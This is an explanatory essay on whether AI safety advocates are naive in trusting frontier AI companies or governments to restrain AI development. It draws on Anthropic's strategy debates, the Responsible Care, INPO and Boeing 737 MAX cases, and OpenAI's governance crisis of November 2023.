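# Are AI Safety Advocates Naive? Trusting Companies and Governments to Regulate Frontier AI Themselves

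## What the charge of naivety says

AI safety advocates believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophic harm, and they work to make that less likely. Some are academics, some campaign for new laws, and some work inside the companies that build the technology. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, belongs to both groups. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that AI could escape human control or help terrorists, and his company competes to build the best AI.

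Critics on the left and the right call these advocates naive for trusting somebody too much, whether companies that promise to restrain themselves or governments that promise to restrain companies. Some advocates have put that trust in writing. Leung (2019), in *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, argued that companies were better placed than governments to solve the collective problems AI creates and had the right incentives to do so.

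Advocates also disagree about whom to rely on. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) divides their plans into two groups. "Plan A" is a global pause on AI development, ideally for decades. Under "Plan C", the race continues, and companies that take the danger seriously try to lead it, stop together when the danger is greatest, and use their lead for alignment research (getting AI systems to do what people intend). By Alexander's account, most of the community prepared for Plan C until about 2023, when public alarm after ChatGPT made a global pause look less hopeless. Some now believe a safety-minded company should pause unilaterally, even if its rivals continue, and Alexander wrote the essay to argue against them. Plan A depends heavily on governments and Plan C on companies, so a critic who distrusts only one of the two disagrees with only some advocates.

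### Why Anthropic builds what it warns about

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the fullest recent account of Anthropic's reasoning. He starts from the claim that the probability of an AI disaster depends on developers' choices: which safeguards they install, how they test them, how well they can look inside a model, and whether they will hold a model back when something seems wrong. Because many actors can build powerful AI, Amodei considered how to build it as well as whether to.

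His answer is the race to the top, the theory that a safety-minded company at the frontier can pull its rivals toward better practice. The company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt. Its reputation for responsible behaviour attracts talented people, and rivals who want to hire them start to act the same way. It also publishes detailed analyses of risk, which help the public oversee the whole industry. If these effects are strong enough, the total danger is lower than if the company had never existed. The argument depends on that comparison, which is hard to check because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic.

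Amodei's main example comes from recruiting. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice X, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies "become much more interested in X". He says customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure. This is one executive's recollection, and he doesn't name the practice, so it shows how the mechanism could work more than how often it has. The account gets some support from CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic who calls the strategy deeply flawed in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

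Amodei admits a difficulty in the theory of a race to the top. The company in the lead can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has spent six years managing this tension, imperfectly, and has often given up revenue or part of its lead to do so. He adds that the theory still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is behind. The theory has no rule for how much of a lead is enough. Anthropic's commercial success makes rivals copy its safeguards, but it also gives them a reason to match its speed.

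Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. According to CA23, Anthropic's conduct shows something close to that, in which the company races to build the most capable AI it believes it can control, then pauses to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 predicts a lead of less than a month, which would leave little time for that research.

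Amodei argues that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might develop it first and the world would lose the benefits. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A few weeks earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had explained that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By September 2026 he thought slowing down made sense, and he wanted the whole industry to do it.

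### Four things advocates may have misjudged

One complaint is that safety-minded companies underrate commercial pressure. Former OpenAI board members Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, argued that self-governance cannot protect the public against the profit motive, and that it had failed at OpenAI despite the company's inventive structure and public-spirited mission. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made the same argument about Amodei, whose company was by then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter post on the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued more bluntly that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and that he was worried about AI but not enough to delay the share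 sale.

Amodei and Karpf agree on more than this suggests. Amodei also writes of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives, and Karpf praises him for doing so. They differ over whether the race to the top is strong enough to offset the race to the bottom. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) put Anthropic's revenue at a rate of $7 billion a year. Ten months later the rate was $65 billion, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic now has much more revenue to lose by acting on principle than it did in 2025, though it also has more to spend.

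Other critics think that Anthropic underrates the state. They argue, as the analyst Ben Thompson did during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, that a company that resists its investors may still find that no government will let a private firm set limits on a technology this powerful. In his October 2025 statement, Amodei listed the company's ties to the Trump administration, including a two-year, $200 million defence agreement, and wrote that he and the administration wanted the same thing. In June 2026 the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, called this a White House shutdown and described the company's position as impossible. The contrast between Amodei's statement and the later restriction is weaker evidence of naivety than it looks, because a conciliatory reply to a public attack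 from a White House official is not a forecast of what the administration will do.

That attack belongs to a third line of criticism, which concerns regulatory capture, where regulation serves the firms it should constrain. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) borrowed an old observation from economists about Prohibition in the United States. "Baptists" supported the ban on alcohol because they sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, while "bootleggers" supported it because they stood to make a fortune selling alcohol illegally. In AI, Andreessen's Baptists are the people who truly fear extinction ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"), and his bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that kept out startups and open-source software.

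The charge of naivety comes from Andreessen's claim that the bootleggers win because the Baptists are "naive ideologues" and the bootleggers are "cynical operators". The Baptists supply the moral case for a law that the bootleggers shape, and the result is a cartel. He thinks this happens even when the Baptists are right about the danger. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers wanted as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail". He writes that those banks are now much larger.

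Andreessen's example is weak evidence. Banks that grew after a law may have grown for other reasons, and he does not show how large they would have become without the law. He also has a stake in the debate, since his firm invests in startups that AI rules might burden. He repeated the analogy in an interview on a podcast that his firm sponsored (Fortune, 2023). By the standard he applies to AI researchers on salaries and grants, readers should discount his view too. Neither the weak example nor his stake refutes the mechanism he describes.

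David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, applied the argument to Anthropic in October 2025. He was responding to Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) had described signs of situational awareness in AI systems as symptoms of something that nobody can fully explain or predict, and called this "inherently very scary". Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes him blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Sacks casts Anthropic as the self-interested bootlegger, so the charge of naivety applies to the advocates who support the laws it favours, not to the company itself.

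Amodei answered by pointing to an exemption in SB 53, the California law on frontier models that Anthropic had supported. The law exempts any company with revenue below $500 million a year, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. This is a good answer on startups but a less complete one on competition among the largest companies, because a growing rival would lose the exemption just as it became a threat to them.

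The two men returned to the subject in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei replied in a long post on X that whether regulation leads to capture depends on the content of the rules, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones. In the argument that followed, Sacks wrote that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, with models waiting for approval while China raced ahead. Kahn sided with Amodei. He wrote that large restaurant chains probably cope with food safety rules more easily than small ones do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. But opening a restaurant costs far less than building a frontier model. Amodei said in the same exchange that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much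 computing hardware. If so, there may be few frontier companies with or without regulation.

People can fear regulatory capture without accepting Sacks's conclusion. Writing from the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

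The remaining complaint is that advocates who ask for state oversight underestimate what governments may do with it. Sacks made a version of this complaint in August 2026, when he called AI "too powerful to centralize". In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti made a libertarian argument that fear of superintelligence was driving decisions that left AI less transparent and in fewer hands. By contrast, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks for stronger international law and calls Amodei's picture of good democracies in an arms race with autocrats "childish". Amodei's plan does rely on that picture, because he wants democratic governments to help set the industry's pace.

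The June restriction on Fable 5 shows that a government will use its power over a model abruptly, as these critics fear. But Washington imposed it without the federal regulator that Sacks was warning against, so safety advocates cannot have given the government all of the power it used.

These complaints also conflict. Karpf wants serious government penalties because he does not trust companies, but Petti and Sacks distrust the governments that would impose them. An advocate who acts on Karpf's warning is therefore open to the criticism from Petti and Sacks.

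### Naivety and hypocrisy

Naivety is a failure of prediction, in which a person sincerely trusts a promise, a company or a law that then fails. Hypocrisy is a fault of motive, since the person never meant the promise or wanted something else from it. Critics of Anthropic often treat the two as the same, although the evidence for each is different.

Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, well before Anthropic existed. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. This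 is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the fear to sell products or win regulation, but it shows much less about how a company that shares the fear will act once money is involved.

Conduct matters more for judging a company's motives, especially when it is a costly signal, an action that shows commitment because it would be expensive for someone insincere. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange from October 2026 in which Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, argued over Anthropic's record in these terms. Calvin listed nine items, including $500 billion of computing deals and the removal of the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei's list included strict filters against biological misuse and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He conceded that Anthropic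 could have handled three of Calvin's items better. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, accepts that Amodei's examples were expensive but thinks that other considerations left the company no choice in several of them, which would make those examples poor evidence of its motives.

Some advocates now make the charge of hypocrisy themselves. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, who posts as So8res (2026), is less sure that building the technology is wrong in itself. He argues that anyone who justifies joining the race by saying they will run it more safely takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that make it a race. He also complains that Amodei changed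 the subject when an interviewer asked him whether AI could kill all humans.

To show naivety, a critic needs a recorded expectation and an outcome that contradicts it. This is harder in Amodei's case because his writings explicitly predict commercial pressure, though he may have misjudged its strength. A broken promise alone doesn't show whether someone failed to foresee the pressure or misjudged how strong it would be. Sincerity is also weak evidence of reliability. Andreessen grants that the "Baptists" who campaign for AI regulation are sincere, and his argument depends on it.

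### What could hold a developer to its word

Three kinds of constraint might replace trust. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that includes no legal penalty for breaking it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published policy on managing catastrophic risk from its models, began as one. Corporate governance means the legal and internal structures that determine who controls a company and for what purpose. State oversight means binding rules, inspection or enforcement by a government.

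The same four questions apply to all of them.

- Who writes the rule? The answer can be mixed even for a law. SB 53 obliges the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, but the protocols are the companies' own.
- Who checks it? Some scholars and policymakers want the state to license private verifiers, which developers would then pay to certify them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the obvious objection in its title, and proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk stands to lose money by getting it wrong.
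- Who can change it? A company can rewrite its own policy in an afternoon. Changing a statute takes a legislature, which makes the rule harder to weaken and also harder to repair.
- What does a breach cost? Amodei compares outside evaluators working inside Anthropic to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties stand behind them.

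Self-regulation is any arrangement in which an institution writes, checks or can change the rules that bind it. The term usually describes companies, but a government that sets limits on its own use of AI is also regulating itself, and the four questions are no easier for it to answer.

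## How self-regulation worked in older industries

Industries tend to adopt codes of conduct after losing the public's trust. Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, found such codes only in industries that citizens and officials thought lacked self-control, could not be trusted or were inherently unsafe. Chemical makers, nuclear utilities and aircraft manufacturers have all policed themselves to some degree, with very different results.

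### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry, because most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

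Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. For instance, a member had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much. Each year the company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. No outsider had to check it. The association could expel members, though it had never expelled one for falling short, and antitrust law limited what other penalties it could use.

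*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. The study followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but the participants were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

The emissions data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, to which American factories must report by law. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on the size of spill that a company must report. That threshold is one pound for the most dangerous chemicals and 5,000 pounds for the mildest, so a pound of the most dangerous counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. The gap between actual and predicted emissions showed whether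 a plant was dirtier than similar plants, and a company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size.

Members polluted more than comparable non-members in 1990 and improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was statistically significant in the main comparison. It disappeared when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company, a test that can detect little when few companies join or leave. They were therefore cautious about saying that Responsible Care had slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

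The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but the improvement sped up mostly among companies that had not joined Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme. In the company-level estimates, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, and members' by about 2. The industry totals don't show this difference, so on their own they would make the programme look like a success. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing public attention to non-members.

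They explain the result with two ideas from economics. Companies with poor records are more likely to join because they have the most to gain from looking respectable (adverse selection). After joining, a company can do the paperwork without making the effort to improve, because outsiders cannot easily tell members apart (moral hazard). *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), an Australian study, had already identified similar collective action problems in the programme.

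The evidence for adverse selection is weaker. Companies that belonged to the association in 1989 were enrolled in Responsible Care automatically, so their poor records don't show that they joined to look cleaner, and King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies to join afterwards. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than non-members. The lack of penalties is a simpler explanation, although a study of one programme without penalties can't show what penalties would have achieved.

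The industry later tightened the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

### The enforcement pyramid

A member of the chemical association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite had explained why a regulator needs both persuasion and punishment. They drew enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion, which is cheap and works on companies that want to comply. If a company does not respond, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspending the company's licence and finally revoking it. The regulator moves back down when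 the company complies. Most cases should stay at the base, because companies know they could eventually lose their licence.

A regulator that begins with trust and escalates when it finds evidence of non-compliance can deal with both willing and unwilling companies without having to judge their sincerity in advance. Punishing every company antagonises those that would have complied willingly, and trusting every company rewards those that would not.

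Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for regulating whole industries. Self-regulation is at the base, and above it is "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules and the state approves them and punishes breaches. They also wanted public interest groups to have the same information as the regulator, so that these groups could object if the regulator grew too friendly with the industry.

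The scheme depends on a regulator that notices breaches while they are small and has penalties it would use. Revoking the licence of a company a country depends on may hurt the public so much that the threat is not credible.

### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry came closer to this model. After the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). No law required it, and the plants pay for it. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe appalling safety practices before the accident and INPO's part in changing them.

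A presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works. INPO staff and experienced people from other plants inspect a site and judge it against a standard of excellence, which is higher than legal compliance. The industry helps develop the standards, but INPO decides on them. It keeps its reports confidential. If managers do not fix a problem, INPO can take it to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to executives being replaced or the plant shutting down. Some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, and a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

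The utilities have a financial reason to accept this. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operators of all American reactors share the cost of a serious accident at any one of them. INPO's ratings also affect a plant's insurance. Jack Devanney, a blogger critical of the government's inspectors, writes that a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could also force a plant to act. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They write that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has twice shown the NRC INPO's assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

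How much of a threat the NRC posed to utilities is open to dispute. After a two-year investigation, the watchdog group POGO accused the NRC in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who* of letting serious safety problems go unfixed for years. If POGO and Devanney are both right about the NRC, shared liability may have done more than the regulator to make INPO effective. Researchers also can't test INPO the way King and Lenox tested Responsible Care, because all the nuclear utilities joined and there are no non-members to compare them with. INPO's reports are confidential, which makes independent checking harder.

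### Boeing's employees as government inspectors

In aviation, the government delegated some of its authority to manufacturers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new American aircraft design before airlines can use it. For more than 50 years, it has let manufacturers' employees do some of this work because they know the product and the agency has limited staff. Regulators in other countries do the same. Under a system the FAA created in 2005, Boeing appointed, paid and supervised the employees who acted for the FAA, known as authorized representatives.

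The fullest account of what went wrong with the 737 MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's approximately 1,500 authorized representatives had about 45 staff, roughly half of them engineers.

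The delegated work included safety documents for MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Committee staff found that authorized representatives had known of warning signs and had not told the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Under federal guidance, pilots are assumed to respond within four seconds. In 2016 a representative asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the concern and made minor changes, but the FAA never learned of the concern. In some of these cases the representatives broke no rule,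 because the FAA did not require them to report such concerns.

Some of these employees cared about safety and raised the right questions with Boeing. But Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model and kept a countdown clock for the 737 MAX in a conference room. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

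FAA managers sometimes overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing. The agency was also slow to impose penalties. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle several enforcement cases and risked another $24 million if it failed to improve. The committee cites a *Washington Post* report that by June 2019 Boeing had missed some of its obligations and the FAA had not imposed the extra penalty.

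Democratic staff wrote the House report, but other investigators reached similar conclusions. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing's arrangements did not give its representatives enough independence, as reported in Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests while the FAA was deciding whether the 737 MAX could fly again.

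Delegation had also coincided with a strong safety record, with one passenger death on U.S. airlines between 2010 and 2018. The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk designs and keep the new and critical ones for itself, and MCAS was new. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against delegating work that the regulator doesn't understand well enough to check than against delegation in general.

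The FAA has since withdrawn and restored a different power, that of certifying that each finished aircraft is fit to fly. It took over these checks from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 the agency and Boeing did them in alternate weeks. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reported that the FAA returned the power to Boeing in July 2026 because both had been reaching similar findings. This sequence is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, except that the FAA moved up the pyramid only after the second crash.

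### The Atomic Energy Commission

A government can have the same conflict of interest as a company. In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of both encouraging a private nuclear power industry and protecting the public from it. The AEC also owned reactors and weapons plants.

In the mid-1960s, scientists at the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) Brookhaven laboratory updated an estimate of the damage that a severe reactor accident could do. The new figures were much worse than those the AEC had published in 1957, and the agency withheld them from the public until 1973. Small-scale tests had also raised doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work, and at hearings that began in 1972, experts from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they shared those doubts. The officials in charge may have sincerely believed that the country needed nuclear power, which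 would have given them a reason to see safety objections as obstacles.

In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would license civilian reactors, and a separate agency would promote nuclear power. The split removed a conflict of interest but did not guarantee strict regulation, and the accident at Three Mile Island happened four years after the NRC opened. The weapons plants remained outside the NRC's authority, so the government continued to regulate its own plants. In 1989 the FBI raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, and the contractor that had run it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

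### When self-regulation held

INPO has the best record of these arrangements, and it differed from the others in several ways. One success is not enough to show which difference mattered most, but the failures help narrow the possibilities.

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders". The chemical association did not qualify because it was part of the industry, and the FAA did not because it had lost track of what Boeing was doing. A separate organisation can still depend on the company it checks, as Arthur Andersen did on Enron, which paid it to audit its accounts. Bank examiners, by contrast, answer to a government. INPO takes money from the plants it inspects, but no single plant can dismiss it.

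Companies also need a reason to care about each other's conduct. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes free riding, in which a failure hurts the whole industry but each company is tempted to leave the work of preventing it to others. Chemical companies shared a reputation, but they could protect it with public relations as well as cleaner factories. Nuclear operators shared the cost of an accident. They also faced less competition because governments regulated the electricity business, so a utility that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to one that didn't.

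Finally, somebody has to be able to measure the results. A law had forced factories to publish their emissions, and without that data King and Lenox could not have shown that Responsible Care was not working. In a later Tuck School of Business article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King also saw a role for impartial checks and for forums where members can revise the rules.

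In these cases, self-regulation worked best as an addition to state power. Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the White House commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, said that if the oil industry copied INPO, the new body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, which gives frontier AI one advantage over the chemical industry in regulating itself. In a small group, each company has more to lose from a shared disaster and can more easily see who is shirking. But frontier developers compete much as Boeing and Airbus do, and no law like the Price-Anderson Act makes them pay for one another's accidents.

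AI also changes faster than the technology in these older industries. INPO could hire people who had spent years running reactors and knew what a good plant looked like, but nobody has that kind of experience with a model more capable than any before it. The FAA's rule of thumb is to delegate what is familiar and keep what is new. A frontier AI regulator that followed it would have to do most of the difficult work itself.

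The largest difference between AI and these industries is that the catastrophes AI safety advocates fear have not happened. Bhopal, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes created the pressure for change in their industries. The AEC is a partial exception, because Congress broke it up after years of public criticism and before any accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. Without past disasters, insurers have little to base prices on, and researchers have no record of catastrophic harm for comparing companies as King and Lenox did.

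Under the enforcement pyramid, a regulator starts with persuasion and escalates to stronger measures if that fails. This is reasonable when the first serious breach is likely to be survivable. If one failure could be catastrophic, the regulator would have to start with stronger measures and justify them with less evidence.

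## OpenAI's nonprofit control under commercial pressure, 2015 to 2025

OpenAI's founders tried to limit commercial pressure on the organisation by setting it up in December 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders to pay. They wanted to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI (2025) recalled in a letter to California's attorney general that the founders had thought donations could fund its development.

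### A structure that put investors second

In 2018 OpenAI published a charter stating that its main duty was to humanity. In the charter's most unusual promise, OpenAI said that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and gave no outsider a say in whether a rival qualified. The charter also gave OpenAI a reason to keep competing, stating that it had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic later justified its own existence in a similar way.

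Within a year OpenAI had decided that it needed billions of dollars. In March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" company in which investors and employees could hold stakes (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI later said the cap was partly meant to reduce the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for profit. But a cap that high would have affected few decisions until the company was already enormously valuable.

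The nonprofit's board controlled the new company and had a duty to the mission, not to investors. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the mission and investors' interests might conflict. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The company's operating agreement gave the mission "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that later opposed OpenAI's restructuring.

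These terms were much stronger than a voluntary commitment because investors had accepted them in writing. But nobody outside OpenAI had the job of checking that it followed them, and the 2019 announcement left OpenAI free to revise the structure as the world changed.

### Five days in November 2023

By autumn 2023, Microsoft had committed billions of dollars in cash and computing credits to OpenAI. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion and would let employees cash out some of their stakes. Three directors had left the nonprofit's board, and six remained.

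At about noon on Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six board members dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They told Altman a few minutes beforehand and gave Microsoft little notice. In a public statement, they accused him of not being "consistently candid in his communications" but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he quit that day. Three senior researchers resigned too.

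On Saturday Microsoft, Thrive and other investors pressed for Altman's return. They had no votes on the nonprofit's board, but the dismissal had put the share sale at risk, which gave employees a financial reason to want him back. The directors agreed in principle to resign and reinstate him, then let the deadline pass.

Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate on Sunday, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati and other executives wanted a new board. The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. Amodei refused to negotiate a deal that could have merged OpenAI with Anthropic.

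On Monday Microsoft appointed Altman and Brockman to its new AI research team. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and apologised publicly for his part in Altman's dismissal.

By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers also joined the board. Taylor had reportedly been on a list of directors that investors drew up. Fortune (2023) called the new board more favourable to Altman. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their seats. Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct and rejoined the board after it, in March 2024.

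No court or shareholder vote had overruled the directors. But most of the company's value lay in its staff, who could leave, and Microsoft had offered Altman a job. If the staff had followed him, the board would have kept legal control of a company with almost no researchers, while the same people continued their work at Microsoft outside the nonprofit's control. That could have been worse for the mission than reinstating Altman. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, defended the old board on these grounds in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. He wrote that the directors gave way when the alternative was the end of the company, and he took this as a sign of good faith.

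Some employees had reasons other than money for signing the staff letter. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she signed because she feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart, according to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. With 97% of the staff signing, anyone who refused would stand out, so the letter is better evidence of the staff's power than of what each employee wanted.

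### Whether the board or the design failed

Many observers blamed the directors. Soon afterwards, an article from the business school IMD said the affair had an air of "desperate amateurishness". Testifying in a lawsuit brought by his co-founder Elon Musk, Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticised the way the board had removed him, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, thought the directors meant well but owed the staff and other stakeholders a convincing explanation. On this account, a better-prepared board with the same legal powers could have won.

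The directors had more evidence than they published. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Sutskever and others had compiled for the board about 70 pages of internal messages and documents accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Publishing some of this on the Friday might have won over part of the staff and made Microsoft more cautious.

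But Murati and Sutskever already knew much of this evidence, and both still changed course. Murati was pressing for a new board by Sunday, and Sutskever signed the letter on Monday. A fuller explanation would therefore have had to persuade people who knew less than they did and had as much to lose. The board's mistakes probably made its defeat quicker, but a design is fragile if it depends on part-time directors holding out for a weekend against the chief executive, the largest investor and nearly all the staff.

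The episode is a less direct test of safety against profit than people often assume, because the directors' stated complaint was about honesty and they were not trying to stop a particular model. Their defeat is good evidence that they could not remove a popular chief executive, but it does not show whether they could have blocked a dangerous product, with or without his support.

### Toner and McCauley's conclusion

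Toner and McCauley drew on this experience to argue against self-governance in The Economist in May 2024, and they called on governments to start building effective regulation. They stood by Altman's dismissal, saying that his "long-standing patterns of behavior", as quoted in Editor & Publisher, had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. They also cited later events, including Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff.

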